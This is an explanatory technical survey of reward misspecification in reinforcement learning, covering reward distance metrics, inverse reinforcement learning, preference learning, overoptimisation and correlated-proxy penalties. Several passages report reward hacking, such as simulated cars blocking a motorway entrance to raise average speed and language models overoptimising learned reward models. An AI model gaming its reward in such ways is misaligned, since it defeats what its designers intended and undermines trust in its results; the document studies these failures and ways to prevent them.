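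Skalse and colleagues also prove that any other distance with both bounds is equivalent to the STARC metrics up to constant factors, meaning that it always lies between a fixed fraction and a fixed multiple of a STARC distance.

The geometry of occupancy measures explains why both bounds exist. The balance conditions confine the polytope of occupancy measures to an affine subspace, so only the reward's projection onto directions within that subspace affects the ranking of policies. Every STARC metric is equivalent, up to constant factors, to the angle between the two projected rewards.

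If that angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Otherwise, there is a direction in the polytope along which the second reward's return stays constant while the first reward's return falls. The larger the angle, up to 90 degrees, the faster it falls. The polytope has some width in every direction within its subspace, so there are always two policies far enough apart for a loss to occur, which gives the lower bound. The upper bound holds because two normalised rewards that are close together give every policy nearly the same return.

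The constant factors can be large, however. The standard metric in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the projected reward as the canonical one. By this metric, the faulty sensor's reward is 0.016 from the true reward instead of 0.18, while the reward with 0.995 for resting is 0.72 away instead of 0.61. Even in this tiny process, the ratio between the two metrics differs about thirteenfold from one reward to the other.

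The loss can also be total when the distance is small. In the process with the instrumental and terminal goals, the polytope is a very flat triangle. The best policy for the proxy that gives 1 at the instrumental goal is the worst policy for the true reward, yet the angle between the projections of the two rewards is 5 degrees, a distance of 0.04. That process averages rewards instead of discounting them, but the geometry is the same. The constant U there must be at least 23. A distance of 0.04 is therefore reassuring only if we know roughly how large U is.

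### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures on random MDPs with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They generated 192 environments with 16 pairs of random reward functions each. For each pair, they moved from one reward to the other in 16 steps and compared the starting reward with the reward at each step, making 49,152 comparisons in total. They measured regret by finding the best policy for each reward and scoring it with the other reward.

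With Euclidean lengths and distances throughout, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for VAL. With the best combination of length and distance tested for each, the correlations were 0.830, 0.861 and 0.873, so most of VAL's lead over DARD disappeared. With the worst combination that included normalisation, EPIC's canonical rewards had a correlation of 0.052. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a variant of VAL that doesn't remove redistribution and so isn't a true STARC metric. It weighted transitions by their probability, which also makes impossible ones irrelevant.

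The design favoured measures that ignore impossible transitions, because each action could realistically lead to only about 5 of the 32 states but the rewards for all 32 were random. A hand-written reward would rarely contain so much irrelevant noise, although a learned one might.

Wulfe and colleagues found such noise in learned rewards. In Reacher, a simulated task where a robot arm has to touch a target, they fitted one reward to numerical labels and another to preferences. Agents trained on the first had an average return of 82.3, and agents trained on the second only 32.8. Yet on transitions from random actions, the EPIC distance to the true reward was smaller for the second (0.165) than for the first (0.182). The DARD distances were in the correct order, with 0.050 for the first and 0.064 for the second, but the gap was small given how much the returns differed. They also found that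 DARD works poorly where neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards, because it then mostly measures noise.

EPIC did better in Gleave and colleagues' own maze experiment. Two learned rewards with distances of 0.04 and 0.07 produced agents that scored about −5.5, close to the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true reward. Two others, with distances of 0.57 and 0.78, led to scores of −27 and −31. The two low-distance rewards also led to better scores than the other two in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

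The researchers then designed a reward function to make the measure fail. It matched the true reward except near a false goal, where it gave a higher reward than at the real goal. The distance was 0.00005 when measured on transitions from an expert, who never went near the false goal, but agents trained on this reward scored −30. Mixing expert and random behaviour raised the distance to 0.40. The reliability of the distance therefore depends on the transitions used to estimate it.

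Researchers still use EPIC to evaluate learned rewards. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning vision-language models brought their rewards closer to the true rewards, as measured by EPIC, in every environment tested. But a smaller EPIC distance doesn't necessarily mean that the trained policy performs better. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies methods that repeatedly revise a reward to improve the trained policy. On two sets of simulated control tasks, the rank correlations between EPIC distance from the reference reward and benchmark score were −0.08 and +0.08, so the distance had essentially no predictive value.

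This is consistent with the regret bound, which allows rewards far from the reference to produce good policies. The methods also stopped training early based on the benchmark score, which could hide the harm from optimising a poor reward further. The transitions came only from a competent policy, the same kind of narrow sample that hid the false goal.

### When the true reward or the environment is unknown

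All three distances need a true reward to compare with, and Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that one is rarely available outside benchmarks. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends distances for datasets that include true rewards. If the true reward exists but takes a lot of time or money to query, a designer can fit a stand-in once and compare other rewards with that. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, another reward's distance to the true reward is at most 0.05 more than its distance to the stand-in. Without any true reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest checking whether rewards learned by different methods end up close together. Agreement is only weak evidence that the rewards are correct, since the methods may make the same error.

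Estimating a STARC distance from samples is harder than calculating it in a small tabular MDP. Skalse and colleagues estimated a version that ranges from 0 to 2 in the Reacher environment. A shaped copy of the true reward should be at distance 0 from it, but the estimate was 0.90. They attribute this to sampling noise, which always increases the distance. The estimates still ranked the rewards as expected, with 1.26 for a reward that added a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated true reward.

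A STARC distance also applies to only one environment. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards with a distance of 0 under one set of transition probabilities can have the maximum distance of 1 under another, however little the probabilities differ. In the two-state example without "rest", the reward of 1,000 for choosing "go" and remaining in A reverses the best choice once "go" occasionally fails, and the distance jumps from 0 to 1.

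Changing the discount factor can have the same effect, because shaping that is harmless at one discount factor can reverse the best choice at another.

EPIC avoids part of this problem because it does not depend on the transition probabilities. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a small grid. The rewards have the same best policy when every move succeeds, but when the agent may slip, only one makes a detour around a dangerous square worthwhile. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27 whether or not the agent can slip, so it reveals the difference even when every move succeeds.

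But Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance that ignores the environment can give a lower bound on regret. If rewards depend only on the states and the agent's actions don't affect which states it visits, every policy has the same return, so regret is zero however different the two reward functions are. Skalse and colleagues recommend calculating the STARC distance with the transition probabilities of the environment where the agent will operate, so a designer must know that environment, or at least be able to sample from it, in advance.

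## Inferring the reward from behaviour and preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, and preference-based methods infer one from comparisons between runs. How much of the reward either method can recover depends on the kind of data and its assumptions about people.

### Learning from demonstrations

An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm relies on a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the demonstrator's policy depends on the reward.

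The simplest model assumes that the demonstrator is optimal. In the two-state example, if the demonstrator always stays, the rewards x for staying, y for going and z for B must satisfy 10x ≥ y + 9z. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies this, because it makes every policy optimal.

Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes and makes costly ones rarer. The probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s is

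π(a | s) = exp(βQ∗(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ∗(s, b))

where the sum runs over all actions b in s, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. At β = 10, a demonstrator with the true rewards, and so an action gap of 0.1, stays 73 per cent of the time. An algorithm that observes this percentage and knows β can work out the gap.

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator compares actions as if all its later choices will be optimal. The maximal causal entropy model instead assumes that the demonstrator follows the entropy-regularised policy, and so accounts for the randomness in its own later choices.

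The inferred reward has to be correct if the aim is to find out what a person wants, but not if the aim is only to imitate them. For imitation, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* mentions a 2007 method that can even find a policy better than the human's.

### Learning from comparisons

The logistic rule that preference-based methods use is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. The probability that a person prefers run τ₁ to run τ₂ is

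P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)]))

where G is the return of a run. The algorithm then picks the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely, by minimising

−Σ log P(the choice that the person made)

over all the comparisons.

Telling apart two runs with nearly equal returns takes many comparisons. Staying forever has a return of 10 and going at once has a return of 9.9, so people whose choices follow the model choose staying only 52.5 per cent of the time. It takes about 1,100 comparisons to have a 95 per cent chance that the majority favours staying.

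### What unlimited data leave open

Even with unlimited data, several reward functions usually fit equally well, so the reward is only partially identifiable. Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions remain possible for each kind of data, assuming the behavioural model is correct and its parameter β is known.

| Unlimited data | Rewards that fit equally well | Enough to find a best policy in the same MDP? |
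|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy that uses every tied best action | All rewards with the same best actions | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximal causal entropy policy | Those that differ by potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Those that differ by shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, or on unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Those that differ only on impossible transitions | Yes |
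| Noiseless comparisons of clips | Always includes positive scaling, and in some processes any change that preserves the order and sign of the rewards | Not always |

In the two-state example, if a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 10 stays 73 per cent of the time, we can infer that 10x − y − 9z = 0.1. This one equation does not determine the three unknown rewards, but the reward functions that satisfy it differ only by potential shaping.

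Noisy comparisons carry more information than noiseless ones, because how often people choose one clip over another shows how much better it is, whereas a perfectly consistent judge reveals only the order. Suppose three outcomes, each of which ends the run, have rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. A consistent judge would rank them the same way if the middle reward were 0.4. But an even gamble between the best and worst outcomes is worth 0.5, so an agent should prefer the middle outcome to the gamble if its reward is 0.6, and the gamble if it is 0.4. The extra information depends on people's mistakes following the assumed formula exactly.

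Records of behaviour can contain less information than the full policy, because they don't show what the demonstrator would do in unvisited states.

### Why the ambiguity matters in a new environment

Ambiguity in the reward that is harmless in the original MDP can cause harm when the transition probabilities change. One cause is redistribution, as in the earlier example where choosing "go" and remaining in A earns a reward of 1,000.

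Restricting rewards to depend only on the state and action rules out redistribution by itself, but doesn't solve the problem. In the two-state example, rewards of 1 for staying, 4.5 for going and 0.6 in B fit the demonstrator's behaviour as well as the true rewards do, because they come from potential shaping with Φ(B) = 5. Now suppose "go" succeeds only half the time and otherwise leaves the agent in A. True potential shaping would give the 4.5 only on arrival in B, but the fitted reward gives it for every attempt. The best policy for the fitted reward keeps choosing "go", which has a true return of 9, compared with 10 for staying.

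A second set of demonstrations, from the environment where "go" often fails, would prevent this mistake. The true action gap there is 0.55, which gives a second equation, 5.5x − y − 4.5z = 0.55. Together, the two equations give y = x − 1 and z = x + 0.1, so the only rewards that still fit are the true ones plus a constant. In a process that never ends, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is optimal, whatever the transition probabilities.

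Skalse and colleagues note that most kinds of data from a single MDP leave similar ambiguity, so mixing them helps less than adding data from other MDPs. Because demonstrations take effort to collect, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing which environments to collect them in. The method first cycles through the available environments to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then picks those that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. The paper proves a bound on the number of demonstrations needed to infer a reward that transfers to any transition probabilities. The rate in this bound doesn't depend on how many environments are available, and in the paper's experiments the method needed significantly fewer demonstrations.

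### Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

All of this assumes that the behavioural model is correct. In 2023, Skalse and Abate asked how far a demonstrator can depart from each model before the inferred reward gives the wrong optimal policies or ranks policies incorrectly.

The optimality model tolerates no departure. Boltzmann rationality does much better if only the best policies matter, because it then tolerates any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Suppose A also has the action "rest", with a reward of 0.5, and someone stays 50 per cent of the time, rests 30 per cent and goes 20 per cent. The algorithm wrongly infers that resting once is better than going, but it still infers that staying is best.

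For the algorithm to recover the whole order of policies, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about β. If the algorithm assumes β = 5 when the true value is 10, it infers action gaps that are all twice their true size, and this positive scaling leaves the order unchanged. Similarly, the maximal causal entropy model can be wrong only about the weight on the entropy bonus.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even if only the best policies matter. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, however small the error in the discount factor, the inferred reward can be at a STARC distance of at least 0.5 from the true one, about the same as for two unrelated rewards. The only exception is a process where actions don't affect the next state. The same result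 holds for errors in the transition probabilities. A slightly wrong value is therefore not guaranteed to give a similar order of policies, contrary to what Skalse and Abate expected in 2023.

The cause is potential shaping with the wrong discount factor. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state example uses γ = 0.9 but the algorithm assumes 0.91, and it infers an action gap of 0.1 from the demonstrator's choices. Rewards of 1 for staying, 11.01 for going and 0 in B fit this gap exactly, because at γ = 0.91 staying is worth 11.11 and going is worth 11.01. At the correct γ of 0.9, staying is worth only 10 under these rewards, so an agent trained on them goes instead of staying. A smaller error in γ has the same effect if the potential is larger.

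If the agent also trains with γ = 0.91, the two errors cancel and it stays. A wrong discount factor therefore matters less when imitating someone in the same environment than when finding out what they want.

The theorem is also a worst-case result, so one bad pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. An algorithm biased towards simple rewards might never select 11.01 for going. If it is given that staying yields 1 and going yields 0, the only reward in B that fits is 1.089, which is close to the true 1.1, and staying remains the best choice at γ = 0.9. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards can help, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

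They also prove that, for every behavioural model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward, small errors in the observed policy can lead to almost the largest possible STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards. For example, at β = 10, a demonstrator stays 50.25 per cent of the time if staying is better by 0.001, and 49.75 per cent if going is better by 0.001. These policies are nearly identical, but the rewards rank staying and going in opposite orders.

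The error matters little here, because a wrong choice lowers the reward by only 0.001. It is still total as measured by STARC distances, which ignore the scale of the reward. However, a very careless demonstrator with β = 0.01 would produce the same percentages if the difference in reward were 1. An algorithm that isn't given β can't determine from a near-even split whether little is at stake.

### Repairing a flawed proxy

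Low error on recorded comparisons doesn't make a fitted reward safe to optimise, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also points out.

Preference-Based Reward Repair, the method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, therefore collects comparisons on the runs that optimisation produces. It starts with a designer's proxy r̂ and learns a correction g, so that the repaired reward is

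r̂(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

In each round, the agent trains on the current repaired reward. People then compare its runs with those of a reference policy, such as an existing controller. The algorithm then refits g to all the comparisons so far.

The algorithm fits the correction using the Bradley-Terry loss and two penalties. The first keeps the correction small on pairs of runs that the original proxy already ranks correctly. The second keeps it small on the run that people prefer in pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly, so the algorithm tends to lower the reward of the worse run instead of raising that of the better one. This suits proxies that give too much reward to bad behaviour. Both penalties fade over time in case the proxy has other faults.

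In the two-state example, suppose the proxy gives 1.12 in B instead of 1.1, so the agent goes to B. Suppose also that the reference policy always stays. With enough comparisons, the algorithm learns that staying is better by 0.1. It might correct the proxy by lowering the reward for going by 0.18, although the error is in the reward for B. The repaired reward then differs from the true one only by potential shaping, so the agent stays.

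The regret guarantee covers a variant that compares other policies when the usual pair would be too uninformative. The guarantee assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and that the return of a run is linear in known features. Total regret over T rounds grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. An earlier method that learns from preferences without a proxy has the same rate and a slightly better constant. So the theorem shows that repairing a proxy need not be much worse than learning from scratch, but doesn't show that it is better.

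The evidence that the method is better comes from experiments on a simpler version, which always compares the agent with the reference policy and isn't covered by the regret bound. Once this version's policy stops changing, it is provably at least as good as the reference policy. But the proof assumes noiseless judgements based on how far each run falls short of optimal behaviour, while the experiments used noisy judgements based on returns.

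The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, giving insulin, setting pandemic restrictions and watering tomatoes. In the traffic task, the proxy rewarded average speed, so the automated cars blocked a motorway entrance to keep other vehicles out. By the end of training, the repair method matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks. After two corrections, it was ahead on three tasks and level with standard preference learning on traffic. In the insulin task, however, optimising the repaired reward for much longer made the policy worse.

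Each result is an average over only three runs. The judgements came from a Bradley-Terry model with the true reward rather than from humans, so the method's assumption about how people judge was correct by design. The experiments used whole trajectories instead of short clips, partly to avoid errors in the preference model, such as people confusing reward with value.

### Ratings or comparisons

Sometimes people or automatic graders give each answer a numerical score. A pointwise method fits a reward to these scores, while a pairwise method fits it to the differences between the scores of answers to the same question. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies which method leads to better decisions when each choice affects only the immediate reward.

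The true reward is assumed to be the sum of a part the model can represent and a part that depends only on the question. The second part might be large for questions where every answer gets a high score. It doesn't affect which answer is best, but it can cause errors in a pointwise method.

In their example, scaled here so that rewards lie between 0 and 8, two questions are equally common and each can receive either of two answers. The first answer is worth 7 on question 1 and 1 on question 2. The second is worth 6 and 0, so it is always worse by 1. But three quarters of the data for the first answer comes from question 2, and three quarters for the second comes from question 1. The average score in the data is therefore 2.5 for the first answer and 4.5 for the second.

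Suppose the model can't distinguish between the questions and has only two candidate rewards: (1, 0), which has the correct difference, and (2.5, 4.5), which matches the averages. The mean squared error is 18 for the correct candidate and 6.75 for the other. With enough data, a pointwise method almost certainly selects the wrong candidate, and its regret remains 1. A pairwise method compares two answers to the same question, whose rewards always differ by 1, so it selects the correct candidate and has no regret.

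When the reward is linear in known features, pairwise methods can have larger random errors than pointwise methods if the data rarely contain informative pairs. In simulations without the question-dependent part, the pointwise method had lower regret in every case where the data included some informative pairs.

Lee and colleagues also compared the methods on language model answers scored by three existing reward models. With 512 scored answers per question, the pairwise method had 9.7 to 24.0 per cent lower regret, depending on the reward model. Its advantage was significant with 64 or more answers per question.

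Without the assumption about the two parts, no method can avoid misspecification entirely. Lee and colleagues prove that, for any learning method, there are cases in which the expected regret is at least

(1/48) × [√(Cε) + R_max √(C log₂|F| / N)]

Here ε is the mean squared error of the best candidate reward, R_max is the largest possible reward, |F| is the number of candidates and N is the number of scores. C measures how poorly the data cover the answers that matter. More data reduces the second term but not the first. The guaranteed loss can still be small, since with C = 2 and a typical error of 10 per cent of R_max, the first term contributes about 0.3 per cent of R_max.

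The pairwise advantage doesn't carry over directly to longer tasks. In the two-state example, the reward in B doesn't depend on any choice made there, but an algorithm that ignored it would lose information the agent needs in A to decide whether to go to B.

### From writing rewards to modelling people

Inferring the reward spares designers from writing it, but they then need a model of the people who supply the data. This can be worthwhile, because a learner using the Boltzmann model finds the best policy from any demonstrator who usually acts well and occasionally tries every other action. A reward written by a designer is also informative, so correcting a proxy can take fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

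However, people depart from the standard models in systematic ways. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people discount the future hyperbolically, for example by dividing a reward t days away by 1 + t. Someone who does this prefers a reward of 10 today to 15 tomorrow, but prefers 15 in 31 days to 10 in 30 days. No fixed discount factor explains both choices, so an algorithm that assumes a fixed factor must attribute the reversal to mistakes or to different rewards. The standard models also leave out people's sensitivity to risk. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that most methods assume a fixed human policy, although people often learn as they act.

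The algorithm may also be wrong about the situation people are judging. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, consider a learner that can't see the full state, which may include a user's beliefs and goals, and has to estimate it from past observations using an imperfect model. Their bound on the error in the fitted reward has one part that shrinks with more comparisons, one from a technique that stabilises the fit, and one from the imperfect model. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove this last part.

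Skalse and Abate describe a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of people's behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced them. Learning the behavioural model from data is harder. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that an algorithm that learns the reward and the behavioural model together from the same behaviour, and favours the simplest overall explanation, always allows degenerate solutions. For example, someone who always stays could be maximising the true reward perfectly or minimising its negative perfectly. Both explanations fit every observation, so the assumption that people generally try to get what they want has to come from a source other than the observed behaviour.

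## What happens as a wrong reward is optimised harder

Optimising a flawed proxy reward often raises the true return at first, because clearly bad behaviour scores poorly under both the proxy and the true reward. The true return then peaks and falls while the proxy return keeps rising. This is a form of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Stopping at the peak would avoid the decline, but a designer who sees only the proxy return can't tell where the peak is.

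### Why the true return can rise and then fall

Suppose a student spends each evening idling, studying or cramming from old exam papers. The true reward is learning, which is 0 for idling, 10 for studying and 6 for cramming. The proxy reward is the exam grade, for which the values are 0, 9 and 10. One evening's choice doesn't affect the next, so the shares of evenings spent on each activity serve as the occupancy measure. The possible shares form a triangle.

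The student starts with equal shares and changes them in whichever direction raises the grade fastest.

| | Idle | Study | Cram | Grade (proxy) | Learning (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Idling reaches zero | 0% | 47% | 53% | 9.5 | 7.9 |
| Best grade | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 | 6 |

Both rewards favour less idling, so both returns rise until no idle evenings remain. After that, the student can raise the grade only by replacing studying with cramming, which reduces learning.

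Karwowski and colleagues show that the same thing can happen in any finite MDP. They consider steepest ascent, which moves the occupancy measure in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. Inside the polytope, the path runs parallel to the proxy's projection. If the angle between the projections of the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true return rises too. The path eventually meets a boundary, where the probability of some action has fallen to zero. It then turns to follow the boundary, and the true return may fall along the new direction.

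In the student's triangle, the angle between the two rewards is 29 degrees. The proxy is 5 degrees from the perpendicular to the edge without idling. The true reward is on the other side of that perpendicular, so the two returns move in opposite directions along the edge. If the true reward were on the same side as the proxy, both would keep rising.

In a larger polytope the path can turn many times. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy return never rises faster, per unit of distance, after a turn than before it. Late in the process the path is nearly perpendicular to the proxy, so moving along it may lower the true return even if the true reward is close to the proxy. Harder optimisation therefore makes a drop in true return more likely.

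Learning algorithms don't follow steepest ascent exactly, although Karwowski and colleagues expect most of them to come close. The pattern doesn't depend on steepest ascent. If the student follows a softmax policy for the grade, the student's learning peaks at about 7.5 when the temperature is near 2.5, then falls towards 6 as the temperature approaches zero.

### How often a drop occurs

Karwowski and colleagues tested this on grid worlds, grids with a cliff, trees, and processes with random transition probabilities. In each environment they drew two random reward functions and used the first as the true reward. They made ten proxies by mixing increasing amounts of the second into the first. For each proxy they computed policies at increasing levels of optimisation pressure, using either an entropy bonus or a Boltzmann-rational policy with a falling temperature.

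This gave 30,400 data points, and the true return fell from an earlier peak in 19.3 per cent of them. In follow-up tests on random processes, proxies at a larger angle from the true reward had larger drops and earlier peaks. Drops were slightly larger at higher discount factors, and the number of states made no detectable difference. The drops were mostly small, and the trend lines fitted in these tests imply an average drop of roughly 1 to 3 per cent of the gap between the best and worst returns.

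The figure of 19.3 per cent is a poor estimate of how often real proxies fail, because designers don't produce proxies by mixing random numbers into the true reward. It does show that a drop isn't inevitable, but also isn't rare, even without an adversary or an unusual environment.

### Stopping before the drop

If a designer knows that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy, there is a rule for stopping in time. Stop as soon as

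(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the projected proxy)

where the distance is between successive occupancy measures. Karwowski and colleagues prove that some reward within the angle θ would fall on the next step exactly when this inequality holds. Until then, every such reward is still rising.

For the student, the projected proxy has a length of 7.8. The grade rises by 7.8 per unit of distance on the first leg but by only 0.7 on the second. When θ is 29 degrees, the threshold is 3.7. The second leg's rate is below that, so the student stops when idling reaches zero, with learning at 7.9 instead of 6.

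The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but the average loss of true reward was large, ranging from 10 per cent in random processes to 44 per cent in the grids with a cliff. The median loss in random processes was only about 0.1 per cent, however, and in some grid worlds stopping early improved the true return by up to 62 per cent.

The losses occur because the rule guards against the worst true reward within the bound. Suppose studying were worth 6 for learning and cramming 10. This true reward is 18 degrees from the proxy, well within the bound of 29 degrees, and full optimisation would give the student 10. The rule still stops at the same point, where learning is 8.1. It suits tasks where avoiding a drop matters more than doing well. If the designer sets θ too small, the rule may not prevent a drop either.

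### Proxies that break down in new situations

The stopping rule treats the proxy as an approximation with a known error, but many real failures don't fit that description. In an often-told story, British colonial officials offered a bounty for dead snakes, and people began to farm snakes to collect it. The count of dead snakes was a reasonable measure until the farms appeared, after which it no longer measured anything the officials wanted.

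The geometry can represent such a case, because a proxy that fails badly in some states can be at a large angle from the true reward if some policy visits those states. But the angle is hard to estimate. Data from familiar behaviour don't include those states, so an estimate based on them will be too small. For example, Gleave and colleagues' reward with a false goal looked almost identical to the true reward until they added random behaviour to the expert's transitions.

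Even a small angle between the proxy and the true reward can be unsafe. In the process with an instrumental and a terminal goal, the best policy under the proxy was the worst under the true reward at an angle of only 5 degrees. The rule therefore helps only if the designer can bound the error over everything the agent might do, which is hardest for the most capable agents.

### Sudden shifts as agents become more capable

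In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an early systematic study of capability and flawed rewards, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine proxy rewards in four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Their main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

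Larger networks typically got more proxy reward, but the true return fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell abruptly at some network size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In the traffic task with small networks, the automated cars merged onto the motorway and slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to block the entrance, which raised the average speed, the proxy for this task.

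In the pandemic task, the proxy left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before clear signs of infection. This kept hospital use and average restrictions low, but could be hard to defend in public.

Capabilities other than network size also affected the true return. Longer training on Riverraid first raised and then lowered it. In the traffic environment, finer control of the cars' acceleration lowered the true return while the proxy return stayed about the same.

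Larger networks did no harm with the other four proxies, although longer training did harm with one of them. Another of the four rewarded a Riverraid agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, when the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints.

A larger network can represent policies that a smaller one can't, so it may reach a part of the polytope where the proxy fails. Extrapolating a smooth trend from small networks would not predict this failure. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed comparing new policies with a trusted one to detect unusual behaviour.

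### What later work on language models found

Language models show the same rise and fall. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised language models against a learned reward model and evaluated them with a separate "gold standard" reward. The gap between the two rewards grew predictably with the strength of optimisation. The gold-standard reward declined more gently with larger reward models and more training data.

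Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found similar declines in methods that train directly on human comparisons without a separate reward model, sometimes before the model had gone through the data once. In best-of-N sampling, which involves no further training, the model generates N answers and the one that a reward model scores highest is used. Hadi Khalaf and colleagues showed that, for a broad class of such methods, the true quality must eventually fall after an initial improvement.

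Two possible remedies have had limited success. Retraining the reward model on new feedback slows the decline, but the benefit shrinks with each round. Reward models that reason before scoring do better on validation tests than those that don't, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses when a policy trains against them.

A proxy that works well under weak optimisation may stop working under strong optimisation, but the evidence doesn't show that it always will. Most of the runs in MDPs had no drop, and larger networks did no harm with four of Pan and colleagues' proxies. Wang and colleagues call the decline "a structural guarantee" of optimising a simplified objective, which is too strong as a general claim.

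### Correlated proxies

To prevent such failures, one needs a definition of a reasonable proxy, and almost no useful proxy is unhackable.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) instead say that reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than a reference policy, such as typical human driving. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The correlation must be positive, because otherwise even the negative of the true reward would count as a proxy. The two rewards may differ by any amount on states and actions that the reference policy never visits.

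Suppose the student usually idles on 20 per cent of evenings, studies on 60 per cent and crams on 20 per cent. Learning then averages 7.2, and the correlation between grade and learning is 0.87. Cramming every evening gives the best grade but reduces learning to 6, so it is reward hacking.

The definition leads to a lower bound on how much a policy π improves on the reference policy π₀. Scale the occupancy measures so that their entries sum to 1, which turns returns into average rewards. Let σ and σ̂ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under π₀. Then

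(J(π) − J(π₀))/σ ≥ (1/r) × [(Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π₀))/σ̂ − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the policy's occupancy measure μ is from the reference policy's μ₀:

χ² = Σₛ,ₐ μ(s, a)²/μ₀(s, a) − 1

To see why this holds, we can standardise both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error with variance 1 that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Changing the policy can raise the average error by at most √χ², so any gain in proxy reward beyond √(1 − r²) · √χ² must come from the true reward.

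If the student cuts idling to 5 per cent, studies on 70 per cent of evenings and crams on 25 per cent, the bound guarantees that learning rises by at least 0.86. The actual rise is 1.3. If the student crams every evening, the bound is −1.25, so it does not guarantee an improvement, and learning falls by 1.2.

This condition is closely related to the early-stopping rule. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so √(1 − r²) is the sine. Both methods require the proxy gain per unit of distance to exceed the sine of the angle between the rewards, but they measure distance differently. The chi-squared divergence grows especially fast when the new policy often does something that the reference policy rarely does.

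The bound also explains how a correlation of 0.995 could be misleading in the process with the instrumental goal. A reference policy that always moves spends 1 per cent of its time at that goal. A policy that stays there forever differs so much from the reference policy that its χ² is 101 (counting only states, since the rewards don't depend on actions). Despite the high correlation, the bound on its improvement is therefore −1.19, almost exactly the true loss.

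### Why penalise changes in occupancy

The bound suggests training the agent to maximise its proxy return minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Developers of language models already penalise departures from a starting model, but they usually measure them with the KL divergence between action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for using the χ² divergence between occupancy measures instead.

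Small changes in action probabilities can greatly change where the agent spends its time. In the two-state example, suppose the reference policy almost always stays and a new policy has a 10 per cent chance of going at each step. The two policies' action probabilities in A differ by only about 10 percentage points, but the new policy spends 47 per cent of its discounted time in B because no action leads back from there. An insulin policy that gives slightly smaller doses can stay close to the reference policy at every step while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can guarantee a lower bound on true improvement.

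For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the whole reply can count as one action, so the two kinds of penalty are the same. They differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

The choice of divergence matters for behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. If the new policy visits a state and action 1,000 times as often as the reference policy does, each visit adds about 7 to the KL divergence but about 1,000 to the chi-squared divergence. The KL penalty can therefore be too weak to prevent an agent from exploiting a rare but very large error in the proxy.

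Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on five tasks. Occupancy measures are hard to compute in large environments, so they estimated the divergence from the output of a second network, trained to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the reference policy's. The table gives the median true return over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher returns are better.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy |
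|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
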